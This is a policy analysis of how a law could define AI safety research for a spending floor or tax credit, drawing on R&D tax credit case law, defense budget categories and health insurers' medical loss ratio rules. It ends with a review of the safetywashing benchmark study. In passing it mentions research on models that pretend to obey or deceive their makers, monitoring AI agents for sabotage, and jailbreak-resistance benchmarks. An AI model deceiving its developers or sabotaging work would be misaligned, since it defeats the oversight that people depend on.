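Section 41 requires a company to set out to discover information. For several years companies and the Treasury disagreed about how new that information had to be, because a company may be uncertain about something that every expert in the field already knows. In *Norwest Corp. v. Commissioner* (1998), which concerned software a bank had developed for internal use, the US Tax Court took the strict view that research must go beyond existing knowledge in the field. It examined eight sample projects and allowed the credit for one.

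The Treasury and the IRS proposed a similar rule later that year, which became known as the discovery test. A company would have to seek knowledge that "exceeds, expands, or refines the common knowledge of skilled professionals" in its field, according to Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs on Research Credit Issued*. It would also have to follow four steps: form hypotheses, design an experiment, run it and record the results, and then refine or discard the hypotheses.

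The Treasury replaced the strict version within three years (Federal Register, 2004). It issued final regulations containing the discovery test on January 3, 2001, and four weeks later, in response to taxpayers' concerns, announced that it would review them. It proposed replacements that December, approved the final version in December 2003 and published it on January 2, 2004. The present regulation states that a company need not seek information beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals.

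The Treasury gave up other requirements. Commenters objected that the four steps did not suit some commercial and industrial research, so the 2001 regulations made them optional. Those regulations also replaced the duty to record results with a lighter duty to document the work as it happened, which the Treasury later dropped. One commenter warned that the looser wording might let companies claim all their design costs, because the right design is never certain when a project begins. The Treasury responded in the final version that uncertainty is not enough and that the company must also have carried out a process of evaluating alternatives.

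A discovery test would help limit relabeling. Preference training by methods that developers have used for years adds little to what skilled professionals know, so the developer in the earlier example could claim only the part of its $700 million that went into new methods. But AI companies keep much of what they know secret, so an auditor would have trouble establishing what is common knowledge. The test might also exclude a team that repeats another laboratory's safety experiment to check the result, even though the public should want such work.

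Strict wording also does little without effective checks. Britain's research tax relief requires a project to seek an advance in the overall knowledge or capability of a field, not just the company's own. This requirement is close to the discovery test. Yet HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, estimated in 2023 that error and fraud made up 16.7 percent of the cost of its research reliefs in 2020–21, or £1.13 billion. The rate was 24.4 percent in the scheme for small and medium-sized companies. HMRC's later estimates are considerably lower, after it demanded more information with claims and checked more of them. The figures include honest mistakes, and a small company claiming for the first time is not much like a frontier AI developer with its own tax department. But the figures suggest that enforcement matters at least as much as the definition.

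### Records, fractions and ordinary costs

Although the Treasury dropped its special documentation rules, a company still has to prove its claim. In *Siemer Milling Co. v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court denied a flour miller's research credits because its records did not show that it had carried out a process of experimentation. A company whose safety team worked informally could lose a credit for the same reason, even if the team's research was good.

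In *Little Sandy Coal Co. v. Commissioner*, a shipbuilder argued that it met the 80 percent threshold because most of a vessel's design was new. The Tax Court rejected the claim in 2021, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in 2023. The fraction depends on the work employees do, not the number of new parts, and the company could not show how much of that work was experimentation. By the same reasoning, an AI developer trying to prove that a project was mostly safety research would need records of how staff spent their time, not just a list of the finished model's safety features.

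The case most relevant to relabeling is *Union Carbide Corp. v. Commissioner*. The company tested improvements to its chemical processes during production runs, sold the output, and claimed the credit for the cost of the raw materials. The Tax Court refused to count the cost of materials that Union Carbide would have bought anyway for ordinary production, and the Second Circuit Court of Appeals agreed in 2012.

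A developer that studies a commercial model during its training is in a similar position. It would have paid for the training run anyway, so only the additional cost of the safety experiments would count, such as extra tests or a second run for comparison. Most of the cost of preference training for a released model would not count. The rule would not exclude the salaries of an existing safety team, because the courts were separating research costs from production costs, not old research from new.

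AI is making records a less reliable guide to how a company did its work. In *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two KPMG tax advisers suggest that companies using AI tools to help write software could document a bug as a failed experiment, because it disproves the hypothesis that the AI's code would work. A report titled "Bug: Page crashes" could become "Failed Experiment: AI-generated concurrency model causes deadlock". They compare this to a crash test that exposes a flaw in a computer-designed car and leads engineers to test new designs.

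The advisers are right that such work can involve real experiments, and they note that no guidance or case law yet addresses it. But a company could also retitle its bug reports without changing how it fixes bugs, so an auditor would have to look for evidence that engineers had compared alternatives. Under a safety credit, a company could similarly describe a customer complaint about a wrong answer as a failed safety experiment.

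### Safety work that the exclusions would leave out

Section 41 excludes several kinds of activity that safety teams do every day, including routine testing for quality control. Designing a new evaluation of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would probably qualify for the credit, because the researchers do not yet know which questions will measure the danger. Running the finished evaluation on each new model looks more like quality control. Excluding that work from a tax credit may be sensible, since developers often have other reasons to test a model before release. The same exclusion in a safety research floor would give developers a reason to move staff from running established evaluations to inventing new ones, whether or not they needed new ones.

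Research after the start of commercial production does not count either. This could exclude interpretability research on a model that is already on sale, although a developer could argue that the research was for the next version. The regulation has a partial exception for medicines. Further clinical testing of an approved drug can still qualify if it aims to establish a new use that the Food and Drug Administration must approve. A safety law could make a similar exception for research into the behavior of released models, because such research sometimes reveals problems that nobody found before release.

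The exclusion for social sciences would affect research on AI governance, and perhaps research on how people come to trust or depend on AI systems. Some important safety questions are partly psychological, such as whether a human supervisor notices an AI agent's mistakes. Section 41 also excludes management studies, so a project to improve a company's procedures for deciding when to halt a dangerous training run might not qualify, even though it could matter more than another experiment.

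Software that a company develops mainly for its own general and administrative functions qualifies only if it is also innovative, involves significant economic risk and has no suitable commercial equivalent. The regulation counts risk management, government compliance and security services among those functions, so a system that a developer builds to watch its own AI agents for signs of sabotage could well face this stricter standard.

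"Innovative" here means that the software would bring a substantial and economically significant gain, such as lower costs or higher speed. "Significant economic risk" means substantial doubt about whether the company will recover its investment within a reasonable time. Neither definition fits a monitoring system whose value lies in preventing a rare disaster. But software used in other qualified research does not have to meet the stricter standard, so it would be easier to claim the credit for a tool that researchers build for interpretability experiments.

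The credit has other limits that would matter to AI companies. Work done outside the United States does not count, so a developer could not claim the credit for a safety team in London. Work also does not count to the extent that someone else funds it, which would affect a company with a government grant. The company must intend the results to be useful in its own products or operations, so basic research for the benefit of the whole field may not qualify, although it is arguably the work that most needs a subsidy. Section 41 does have a separate credit for payments to universities and certain other organizations for basic research.

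### The dispute over rented computing

The credit also depends on what a company pays for. *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, explains that researchers' wages and supplies generally qualify, while equipment and buildings generally do not. A developer that buys chips for its research therefore gets no research credit for them. Payments for the right to use someone else's computers in qualified research, however, can qualify under Section 41.

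In June 2026, OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule on rented computers. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, supports the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He explains that under the current regulations, someone else must own and operate the computer, it must be off the company's premises, and the company must not be its "primary user". These conditions prevent a company from claiming the credit by, in effect, renting its own computer to itself.

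The dispute is about what "primary user" means in a modern data center. An AI company may reserve thousands of chips for its exclusive use, for security and steady performance. If each chip or rack is a separate computer, the company is clearly the primary user and may lose the credit. If it is buying a service from a much larger data center, it may be one customer among many rather than the primary user.

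Leahey would presume that the company is buying a service if the provider owns, operates and maintains the equipment, keeps it off the company's premises and bears the burdens of ownership. The IRS could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the company bears the risk that the hardware will lose value. This seems a sensible way to keep the anti-abuse rule without penalizing ordinary contracts. It would also increase the subsidy for capability work, since it would apply to every qualifying experiment.

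A safety credit that used the same cost rules would treat similar research very differently depending on how the developer obtained its computing. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on salaries for a safety team and $200 million on computing. If it owns the chips, about $100 million qualifies. If it rents ordinary shared capacity, up to $300 million qualifies. If it rents chips reserved for its own use, perhaps to protect an unreleased model from theft, how much qualifies depends on the "primary user" rule. A drafter who wants to encourage large safety experiments should specify in the statute which computing costs qualify, rather than carry over the dispute about that rule.

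### Adding a safety purpose

The main obstacle to borrowing section 41 is that it treats both better performance and better reliability as qualifying purposes. A company can qualify by training its model to solve harder problems or to make fewer dangerous mistakes. The IRS has therefore never needed to distinguish safety research from capability work, and decades of cases provide no method for doing so.

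A drafter could keep the rules on uncertainty and experimentation but replace the four qualifying purposes with one, such as reducing the risk that an AI system causes serious harm. This test would be hard to apply to work with two purposes. All preference training that includes some refusals could qualify if safety need only be one purpose, but if safety must be the only purpose, a developer could lose the credit for interpretability research that its product team had also requested.

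Australia takes a middle position in part of its research tax incentive, which distinguishes core experiments from activities that support them. A supporting activity that also produces goods or services counts only if its "dominant purpose" is to support the experiments. If a safety law used this standard, a preference training run for a commercial chatbot would normally fail, because the developer's main purpose is to make a product to sell. A run designed to test whether a model can learn to pretend to obey would pass, even if it also produced a useful training technique.

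The result would depend on how the developer divided its work into activities. It might describe all $700 million of preference training as one activity with a commercial purpose, or it might separate $150 million of refusal training and claim that this part was mainly for safety. The narrower claim might be fair, and an auditor could check it by asking who requested the training, which results managers used to judge it, and whether the work would have continued if it had made the model safer but less popular.

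Under the US regulation, whether software counts as being for internal use depends on the company's intent at the start of development. A safety law could also look at intent at the start, and require a short written plan that states the safety question and the alternatives to test before the work begins. This would make it harder for a company to relabel other work as safety research at the end of the tax year.

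The regulation also has a formula for software that serves both a company's own administration and outside customers. The company first separates any part that serves only outsiders, which is exempt from the stricter standard for internal software. If it expects outsiders to account for at least 10 percent of the use of the rest, it may count 25 percent of its qualifying spending on that remainder.

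A safety law could similarly count dedicated safety work in full and a fixed share of mixed work. At 25 percent, the developer in the earlier example could count $175 million of its preference training. Adding the $300 million for its safety teams brings the total to $475 million, well short of the $1 billion the floor requires. The fixed share would be somewhat arbitrary because a company has no good measure of how much of a training run serves safety, whereas it can estimate customers' use of software from processing time or data transfers. The formula would still limit how much a company could gain by relabeling.

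### Safety research alongside the existing credit

Because the existing credit already subsidizes much of a developer's research, the gain from relabeling that work as safety research depends on how much more generous the safety credit is. CRS estimates that the research credit's effective rate averages 8.2 percent. At that rate, a company with $700 million of qualifying preference training would receive about $57 million. At the 25 percent rate that ARI proposed for a safety credit, it would receive $175 million. If the company could not claim both credits for the same work, it would gain about $118 million by relabeling.

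The credit's effective rate is much lower than the statutory rates of 20 and 14 percent because Congress tried to reward only additional research. Under the 20 percent version, a company receives credit for research spending above a base amount, but the base cannot be less than half of its current research spending. Nearly all companies have a base equal to this minimum, so the effective rate is usually 10 percent.

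The 14 percent version applies to spending above a base amount, which is half of the company's average research spending over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents this year, but it also raises the base in each of the next three years, which reduces the credit by about 2.3 cents each time. The company eventually loses 7 of the 14 cents, but the delay makes the loss slightly less costly, so CRS puts the effective rate at about 8 percent. CRS concludes that the present structure targets additional research no better than a flat credit would. A legislature that wants a safety credit to pay only for new work therefore may not achieve this with a base amount.

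Section 41 contains the rule on consistent classification that a safety credit would need. A company that calculates its base from past spending as a share of revenue must classify its earlier expenses the same way as its current ones.

The credit could also help to enforce a floor. If the law used the same research figure for both, a developer that reported a smaller research budget to meet the floor more easily would also reduce its credit. The developer from the earlier example could still meet the floor by reclassifying $7 billion of its research as product engineering. But if all of that spending had qualified for the credit, the developer would give up roughly $574 million a year at the effective rate of 8.2 percent. It would have little reason to do that to avoid moving $700 million into safety research. The deterrent would be weaker for a developer that owns most of its chips, because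 their purchase price does not earn the credit.

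## Definition by spending category: defense budgets and health insurance

Under a definition by spending category, a developer would have to classify all of its research spending, whereas a company claiming the research tax credit classifies only the spending it wants to claim. A regulator would publish the categories and the rules for each, the developer would assign every research cost to one of them, and auditors would check the assignments. Research would qualify as safety research if it belongs in the safety category.

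The best argument for this approach is that the categories have to add up to the whole research budget. If the developer in the earlier example counted its $700 million of preference training as safety research, it would have to report $700 million less for product development. Anyone who compared the report with the previous year's would see both changes and could ask what had changed in the work. Accountants also routinely sort costs under published rules, and a regulator can usually revise an accounting manual faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

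The Defense Department sorts more than $140 billion of research spending a year this way. The rule for health insurers is a closer model for a safety research floor because it sets a legal minimum.

### How the Defense Department sorts research

The Defense Department, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, divides its research budget into eight "budget activities", numbered 6.1 to 6.8. The table condenses the definitions in the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation* (2017), whose chapter on research dates from September 2022. The fiscal year 2025 spending figures come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

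| Budget activity | What belongs there | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 Basic research | Study of fundamentals "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind" | $2.7 billion |
| 6.2 Applied research | Study of ways to meet a recognized need, short of developing a system | $6.2 billion |
| 6.3 Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes that show whether a technology is feasible | $9.8 billion |
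| 6.4 Advanced component development and prototypes | Tests of prototypes in realistic operating conditions | $35.7 billion |
| 6.5 System development and demonstration | Engineering of a particular system before full production | $23.9 billion |
| 6.6 Management support | Test ranges, upkeep of laboratories and similar support | $12.7 billion |
| 6.7 Operational system development | Upgrades to systems already in service or approved for full production | $51.4 billion |
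| 6.8 Software and digital technology pilot programs | Buying, developing and maintaining software in approved pilot programs | $0.9 billion |

Several of the boundaries depend on events that an auditor can verify. A program in 6.5 must have passed Milestone B, a formal approval to begin engineering a system for production, while work in 6.2 and 6.3 comes before that approval. Projects in 6.3 generally fall between levels 4 and 6 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness. Each budget line has a code that shows its category. For example, 0602 marks applied research.

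Analysts and members of Congress pay particular attention to the first three categories, together called science and technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they see this work as the source of knowledge for future military systems. Most of the later categories apply existing knowledge to current or near-term needs. According to a January 2026 update of the primer, science and technology accounted for $18.9 billion, or 13 percent, of the department's main research budget in fiscal year 2025.

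Defense experts have long recommended that science and technology receive 3 percent of the department's total budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has not appropriated that much since fiscal year 2005, and the share in 2025 was 2.5 percent. The department could have closed the shortfall of about $3.8 billion on paper by relabeling roughly a tenth of its 6.4 spending as 6.3, but it kept reporting figures below the goal. This is mildly encouraging for a spending floor based on categories. However, the 3 percent is only a recommendation, so the department had much less reason to relabel work than a company facing a fine would have.

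The categories sort work by how close it is to use, not by its purpose. In fiscal year 2025 the Army had three budget lines named for artificial intelligence and machine learning: $9.9 million for basic research, $17.1 million for applied research and $25 million for advanced technology development. A reader of the budget can tell how mature each body of work is, but not whether it made the Army's AI systems safer or more powerful. Safety research can pass through the same stages as capability work. Interpretability research, for example, could belong in 6.1 if it studies how neural networks represent ideas, in 6.3 if it produces a prototype lie detector for models, or in 6.7 if it adds the detector to a system in service.

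An AI law could still use maturity as an additional condition. If the law counted only work at the equivalent of 6.1 to 6.3, a developer could not count most preference training of models already on sale. The developer also could not count new safeguards for those models, even though the public benefits from such safeguards immediately.

### Whether the money matched the label

Over six years, several groups complained that the Defense Department was spending basic research money on work that did not fit the department's definition of basic research. Congress had the department commission a study, the National Research Council's *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005). The council, the research arm of the National Academies, appointed a committee that interviewed about 140 program managers and researchers at seven defense organizations and 14 universities, held open sessions,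 and reviewed documents describing the research.

The committee questioned the classification of only a small percentage of the work it sampled, and concluded that no significant amount of 6.1 money had gone to projects typical of 6.2 or 6.3. This is some of the best available evidence that people can apply research categories honestly over many years. It is weaker evidence than an audit would provide, because the committee saw only a sample, did no statistical analysis, and relied on interviews with many people who managed or received the money. The committee also found no comprehensive record of what happened to 6.1 funds after the budget year began.

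The definition itself deserved little of the credit. Taken literally, it would deny 6.1 money to any researcher with a specific use in mind, and the committee thought this would disqualify a good deal of valuable work. Program managers avoided the problem by ignoring the literal meaning and using their judgment. Several senior managers told the committee that the phrase about applications mainly served budget accounting. The committee proposed replacing it with a requirement that the research have "the potential for broad, rather than specific, application". Seventeen years later, the department's 2022 definition still contained the phrase.

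The National Research Council concluded that good management of basic research depends on experienced program managers with real authority. That finding is less reassuring for an AI law, because a defense program manager earns nothing by calling a project basic research, while the accountants who classify a developer's projects would work for the company that has to meet the spending floor.

The committee also found that managers were moving money within 6.1 from open-ended exploration to work with a clearer near-term use, which was easier to justify. Both kinds of work met the definition, so the category totals did not show the shift. A developer required to meet a minimum for safety research spending could do the same by cutting risky research on whether models can deceive their makers and expanding safety work that also pleases customers. All of the spending would still qualify, and the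 total would not change.

Auditors probably cannot settle doubtful cases by asking the researchers. Many of the university scientists and research managers the committee met did not know whether 6.1 or 6.2 money was paying for a given project. The committee saw no great harm in this, since it had not kept good scientists from doing the work. But it suggests that the difference between two neighboring categories may exist only in the accounts.

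### When the total changes and the research does not

In July 2016 the White House budget office narrowed "development" in the federal definition of research and development to experimental development, meaning systematic work that produces additional knowledge and aims at new or better products or processes. The change excluded "pre-production development", which is non-experimental work on a product before full production, such as tooling. The guidance gave the Defense Department's category 6.7 as its example of excluded work.

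The new definition greatly reduced reported spending, according to *Statistical Definition of Development Clarified* (2021) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which compiles federal research figures. For fiscal year 2017, the government reported $125.3 billion of research and development, compared with $155 billion under the old definition. The change removed almost $30 billion, or 19 percent of the old total, from the statistics without canceling any projects. NASA also removed about $2 billion of its development spending from its reports.

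There was a good case for the change, since NCSES notes that many of the contractors who received 6.7 money did not consider much of the work to be research and development. But government bodies still define research and development differently. The budget office's totals leave out the management costs in 6.6, while NCSES includes them because international standards treat the cost of running research as part of research. In a more recent NCSES table, *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*, only $96.7 billion of the department's $148.1 billion research budget for fiscal year 2024 counts as research and development.

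For a safety research floor, a change like this would alter the amount a developer has to spend. Suppose the regulator removed the same 19 percent from the $10 billion research budget in the earlier example:

| | Original definition | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $10 billion | $8.08 billion |
| Safety research required at 10% | $1 billion | $808 million |
| Existing safety research | $300 million | $300 million |
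| Shortfall | $700 million | $508 million |

The developer would owe $192 million less safety research because of a footnote in an accounting manual. The narrower definition might still be right, since routine engineering is not research and the definition would also keep routine preference training out of the safety category. But the legislature should set the percentage and the definition together, and require the regulator to recalculate the percentage whenever it changes the definition.

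Honest mistakes can be just as large. From fiscal year 2000 to 2007, the Air Force left its 6.7 spending out of a federal survey of research funds because it had misunderstood the instructions. Yamaner reported that the correction for 2007 added $13.5 billion, which more than doubled the Air Force's reported research and changed the federal total by 12 percent. The error went uncorrected for eight years, so a regulator should not assume that it would spot a much smaller one in a private company's accounts. Regular audits would help, as would comparing the figures with the company's tax return.

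### A company's own research and a customer's contract

A private contractor has more to gain from how its research spending is classified than a government department does. Defense contractors do some research on their own initiative, called independent research and development. They may treat it as overhead and spread the cost across all of their contracts, including those with the government, but they must charge research that a particular contract requires to that contract. In fiscal year 1990, 121 contractors spent $7.3 billion on independent research and related costs, according to Braden's trial court opinion in *ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States*.

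Suppose a contractor does 60 percent of its business with the government and spends $10 million improving a product. If the improvement is independent research, the government pays about $6 million of the cost through its contracts. If it is part of a commercial customer's contract, the government pays none of it.

ATK, a maker of rocket motors, had a dispute of this kind over its Castor IVA-XL motor, which straps onto a launch vehicle to add thrust. ATK believed the motor would sell better if the company improved the design and test-fired the new version. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries wanted the improved motor for Japanese government rockets and agreed to pay for fitting it to them, but refused to pay for the general upgrade, so ATK treated the upgrade as independent research. In 1999 a Defense Department contracting officer rejected this treatment because ATK could not have supplied Mitsubishi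 without doing the work.

*ATK Thiokol, Inc. v. United States* concerned a rule that excludes work "required in the performance of a contract" from independent research. The government thought this covered anything a company had to do to fulfill a contract, even if the contract did not mention it, while ATK thought it covered only what the contract specifically demanded. Writing for the appeals court, Judge Bryson (2010) found the wording ambiguous and its drafting history inconclusive. He decided for ATK because the same phrase already had the narrower meaning in the rules on the cost of preparing bids.

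The government warned that contractors would "game the system" by shifting the costs of commercial contracts onto the public. Bryson answered that the rules were meant to encourage research that benefits many contracts, and that the government's reading could make the first buyer of a new product bear the whole cost of developing it. Those are good reasons for the outcome, but contractors still have an opportunity to shift costs. In an earlier case, a trial court had held that a commercial contract to deliver ships implicitly required the design work, which therefore did not qualify. Crowell & Moring's *Design Effort Explicitly Excluded From Commercial Contract Work Qualified As IR&D* points out that ATK and Mitsubishi had specifically negotiated a price that left the disputed work out. A company with careful lawyers can therefore influence how its research is classified before the research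 begins.

AI developers would face the same question. A bank might want an AI agent that outsiders cannot trick into revealing customer data, and the developer might need to do new research before it could sell one. If a safety law excluded only research that a customer's contract specifically required, the developer could leave the research out of the contract and count all of it toward the floor. If the law excluded all research that a sale depended on, it would exclude much of the work on making AI agents secure.

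ATK's defense relied partly on a practice worth copying: the company had written down and disclosed how it decided which research costs were overhead, and the Defense Department had reviewed the practice periodically from 1990 to 1997 and approved it. A safety law could require each developer to file its classification rules in advance and apply them to every project. The developer could still choose rules that favored it, but it could not choose a different rule for each project after seeing how far its spending was from the floor.

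### The spending floor for health insurers

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set a minimum for the share of premiums that health insurers spend on their customers' health. The minimum is 80 percent for insurance sold to individuals and small employers and 85 percent for large employers. The share is called the medical loss ratio:

medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and fees)

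eCFR's *Formula for calculating an issuer's medical loss ratio* sets out the calculation, which includes an adjustment for insurers with few customers. Insurers report their figures by state and by type of market. If an insurer falls below the minimum, it must pay the difference to its customers as a rebate.

Quality improvement is the part that resembles safety research, because it consists mostly of the insurer's own activities and their purpose matters. Under eCFR's *Activities that improve health care quality*, an activity must meet four conditions:

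- The insurer must have designed it to improve health care quality.
- It must make good health outcomes more likely, in ways that the insurer can measure objectively.
- It must serve individual customers or defined groups of them, although benefits to other people are allowed if they add no cost.
- It must rest on evidence-based medicine, accepted clinical practice or criteria from recognized professional or government bodies.

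Paying a nurse to call patients after they leave the hospital, to prevent readmission, would normally qualify. Marketing, claims processing and activities designed mainly to control costs do not. Anything the regulation does not mention is excluded unless the government approves it, so an insurer cannot profit by counting a new kind of expense until an auditor objects.

Even so, some insurers stretched the category. Until 2022 the regulation, *Activities that improve health care quality* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013), counted "expenditures for activities" that improved quality. These insurers read the phrase to include part of their general overhead, such as office space, human resources, executives' salaries and marketing, while others counted only the direct cost of their programs. The broader reading had some basis, since a nurse who calls patients needs an office, but two companies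 running identical programs could report quite different ratios. Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting* traces the government's proposal for a stricter rule to such expenses.

A small amount of overhead can decide whether an insurer owes a rebate. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion in premiums after taxes and fees, and must meet the 80 percent minimum:

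| | Direct costs only | With overhead added |
|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | $780 million | $780 million |
| Quality improvement | $10 million | $20 million |
| Medical loss ratio | 79% | 80% |
| Rebate | $10 million | $0 |

Each relabeled dollar saves this insurer a full dollar, while ARI's proposed credit would give a developer 25 cents per relabeled dollar. An insurer already at 88 percent would gain nothing by relabeling. A developer that met an AI spending floor without relabeling would also gain nothing, so auditors should concentrate on developers whose reported spending is just above the minimum.

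The final rule, published in the Federal Register on May 6, 2022, limited quality improvement to costs "directly related" to the qualifying activities. Some insurers had also avoided rebates by paying bonuses to doctors and hospitals when the insurer's own ratio was too low, and counting the bonuses as medical claims. Where the insurer and the medical group had the same owner, that owner kept the money. The rule now counts bonuses only if they depend on clear, measurable and documented standards of clinical care or quality. In 2024 the government also revised the corresponding standards for Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes, to prohibit certain costs from counting as quality improvement, according to Milliman's *Final Rule CMS-2439-F* (2024).

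In 2018 the government tried to avoid the sorting problem with a rule that let insurers count a flat 0.8 percent of premiums as quality improvement without tracking what they spent. This spared them paperwork, but an insurer that spent nothing on quality received the same allowance as one that spent 0.8 percent. A federal court in Maryland struck the option down in 2021. A safety law that counted a fixed share of all research as safety research would have the same flaw. The earlier formula for mixed work, which counts a fixed share of preference training, is safer because the developer must at least show that it did the training.

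Despite the disputes, the minimum has cost insurers money. They owed about $2.5 billion in rebates for 2019 and about $1 billion for 2021. If relabeling had been easy enough, they would have owed almost nothing. The rebates do not prove that patients received better care. Because the minimum is a percentage, it limits the share of premiums that an insurer can keep for administration and profit, but not the dollar amount. An insurer whose medical costs and premiums both rise can therefore keep more money.

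### Where an AI rule would differ

Health insurers have little room to relabel spending because nearly all of what counts is medical claims, which usually come with a bill from an outside doctor or hospital and a patient who can confirm the treatment. Quality improvement is typically less than 1 percent of premiums, but regulators still had a good deal of trouble with it. Under a spending floor for AI safety research, almost all of the qualifying spending would be on internal work, like quality improvement.

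A drafter could narrow the difference by treating payments to outsiders separately. If a developer pays a university to study its models, an auditor can examine the contract and invoice and speak to people who do not work for the company. The law could count such payments with few questions and require more evidence for internal projects. It would need to exclude institutes that the developer owns or controls, for the same reason that regulators had to restrict bonuses to affiliated medical groups. It should also avoid pushing too much research outside the company, because the developer's staff may be the only people with full access to its most advanced models.

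Insurers can also rely on medical standards that outside professional bodies have written. Song and colleagues found that AI safety researchers do not yet agree even on their terms, so a regulator would have to write much of the rulebook itself. The first edition would probably contain a phrase as loose as "expenditures for activities", and the insurers' experience suggests that tightening it could take a decade. A law could shorten that period by requiring developers to publish their classification rules, which would make differences between companies visible in the first year.

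Congress also sees the category of each defense budget line before it appropriates the money, and changing the category later would attract attention. An AI law could similarly require developers to include a category code in the written plan suggested earlier for each project, and to report any later change to the code and the reason for it.

Putting each cost in a single category works poorly for preference training, which would count entirely as safety research or not at all. Insurers are allowed to split an expense between categories in proportion to its uses, but that requires a defensible way to measure the uses, which is particularly hard for computing. A simpler solution is a third category for work that serves both purposes, which the developer must report but cannot count toward the floor. The developer in the example would then report $300 million of safety research, $700 million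 of mixed work and $9 billion of other research. It would have no reason to inflate the mixed figure, and legislators would learn how large it was before deciding whether any of it should count toward the floor. If they later gave it partial credit, developers would again have an incentive to relabel spending, but legislators could compare the new claims with several years of uninflated figures.

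## Definition by measured effect on safety and capability

Under the effect test that AI researchers have proposed, a project counts as AI safety research only if it improves safety more than it improves general capability, regardless of its field, its purpose or where it appears in the accounts.

An effect test is the most direct answer to relabeling, because renaming research does not change its measured effect. If the developer in the earlier example reclassified its $700 million of preference training as safety research, the regulator could ask how much safer and how much more capable the training had made the model. Auditors also would not have to judge motives. A company that improves security only to win customers would still qualify if its method made the model safer without making it more capable. Like a purpose test, an effect test would cover new methods without an amendment.

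### Differential technology development

The test grew out of an older idea about the order in which technologies arrive. Wikipedia's *Differential technological development* (2006) describes a strategy of delaying harmful technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, give the example of low-emission technologies, whose early development can limit climate change. They trace the concept to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the Mohists of ancient China may have been among the first to practice it. The Mohists spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make attacking a city impractical.

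In these examples, the protective technology is fairly easy to tell from the dangerous one. City walls and siege engines are separate objects, and officials can measure how much carbon dioxide a power plant emits per unit of electricity. AI has no comparable measure, and the same model contains both the protective and the dangerous technology.

### Measuring one method twice

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turn the idea into a test for individual research methods. They imagine a researcher trying to improve model A's score on some measure of safety. The researcher could produce model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. Model C involves capability spillover, which they call a "capabilities externality". The spillover's effect on overall risk is unclear, because a more intelligent model makes fewer mistakes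 but can do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal.

They therefore recommend measuring each method's effect on both a safety goal and general capability, such as accuracy at recognizing photographs. They apply this to anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at this task, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model much more accurate, so the two effects can be separated in at least this field.

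Hendrycks and Mazeika also show how a safety goal can turn into capability work. Training on users' preferences tends to make models smarter, because users prefer smarter models. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest or making it answer more questions correctly, which capability researchers already work on.

Hendrycks and Mazeika hold that safety research should improve safety more than it would have improved anyway. This standard suits a law well, since the public gains little by paying for improvements that would come with the next product. Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems can be studied without them, and that other people will advance capability in any case. Their reply is even stronger under a tax credit, because a developer will build its next model with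 or without the credit.

However, "more than" is hard to write into a statute. If a method adds 12 points on a safety test and 6 points on a capability test, the comparison means little, because 1 point may be a large gain on one test and a trivial one on the other.

### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early attempt to measure the relationship between safety and capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress. The paper examined whether benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) measure anything about safety that capability does not already explain.

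They tested 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. Each model took 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. Ren and colleagues put the 12 sets of results on a common scale, so that each had an average of 0 and the same spread, and combined them into one number per model:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

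Here each *z* is the model's result on one benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination on which the models differ most. The resulting score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3 percent in the base models'. A model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others, so a single capability score is a reasonable summary. Among base models, the score also had a correlation of about 0.96 with the computing power used in training.

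Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings have the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
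|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | HarmBench | −0.31 |
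| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

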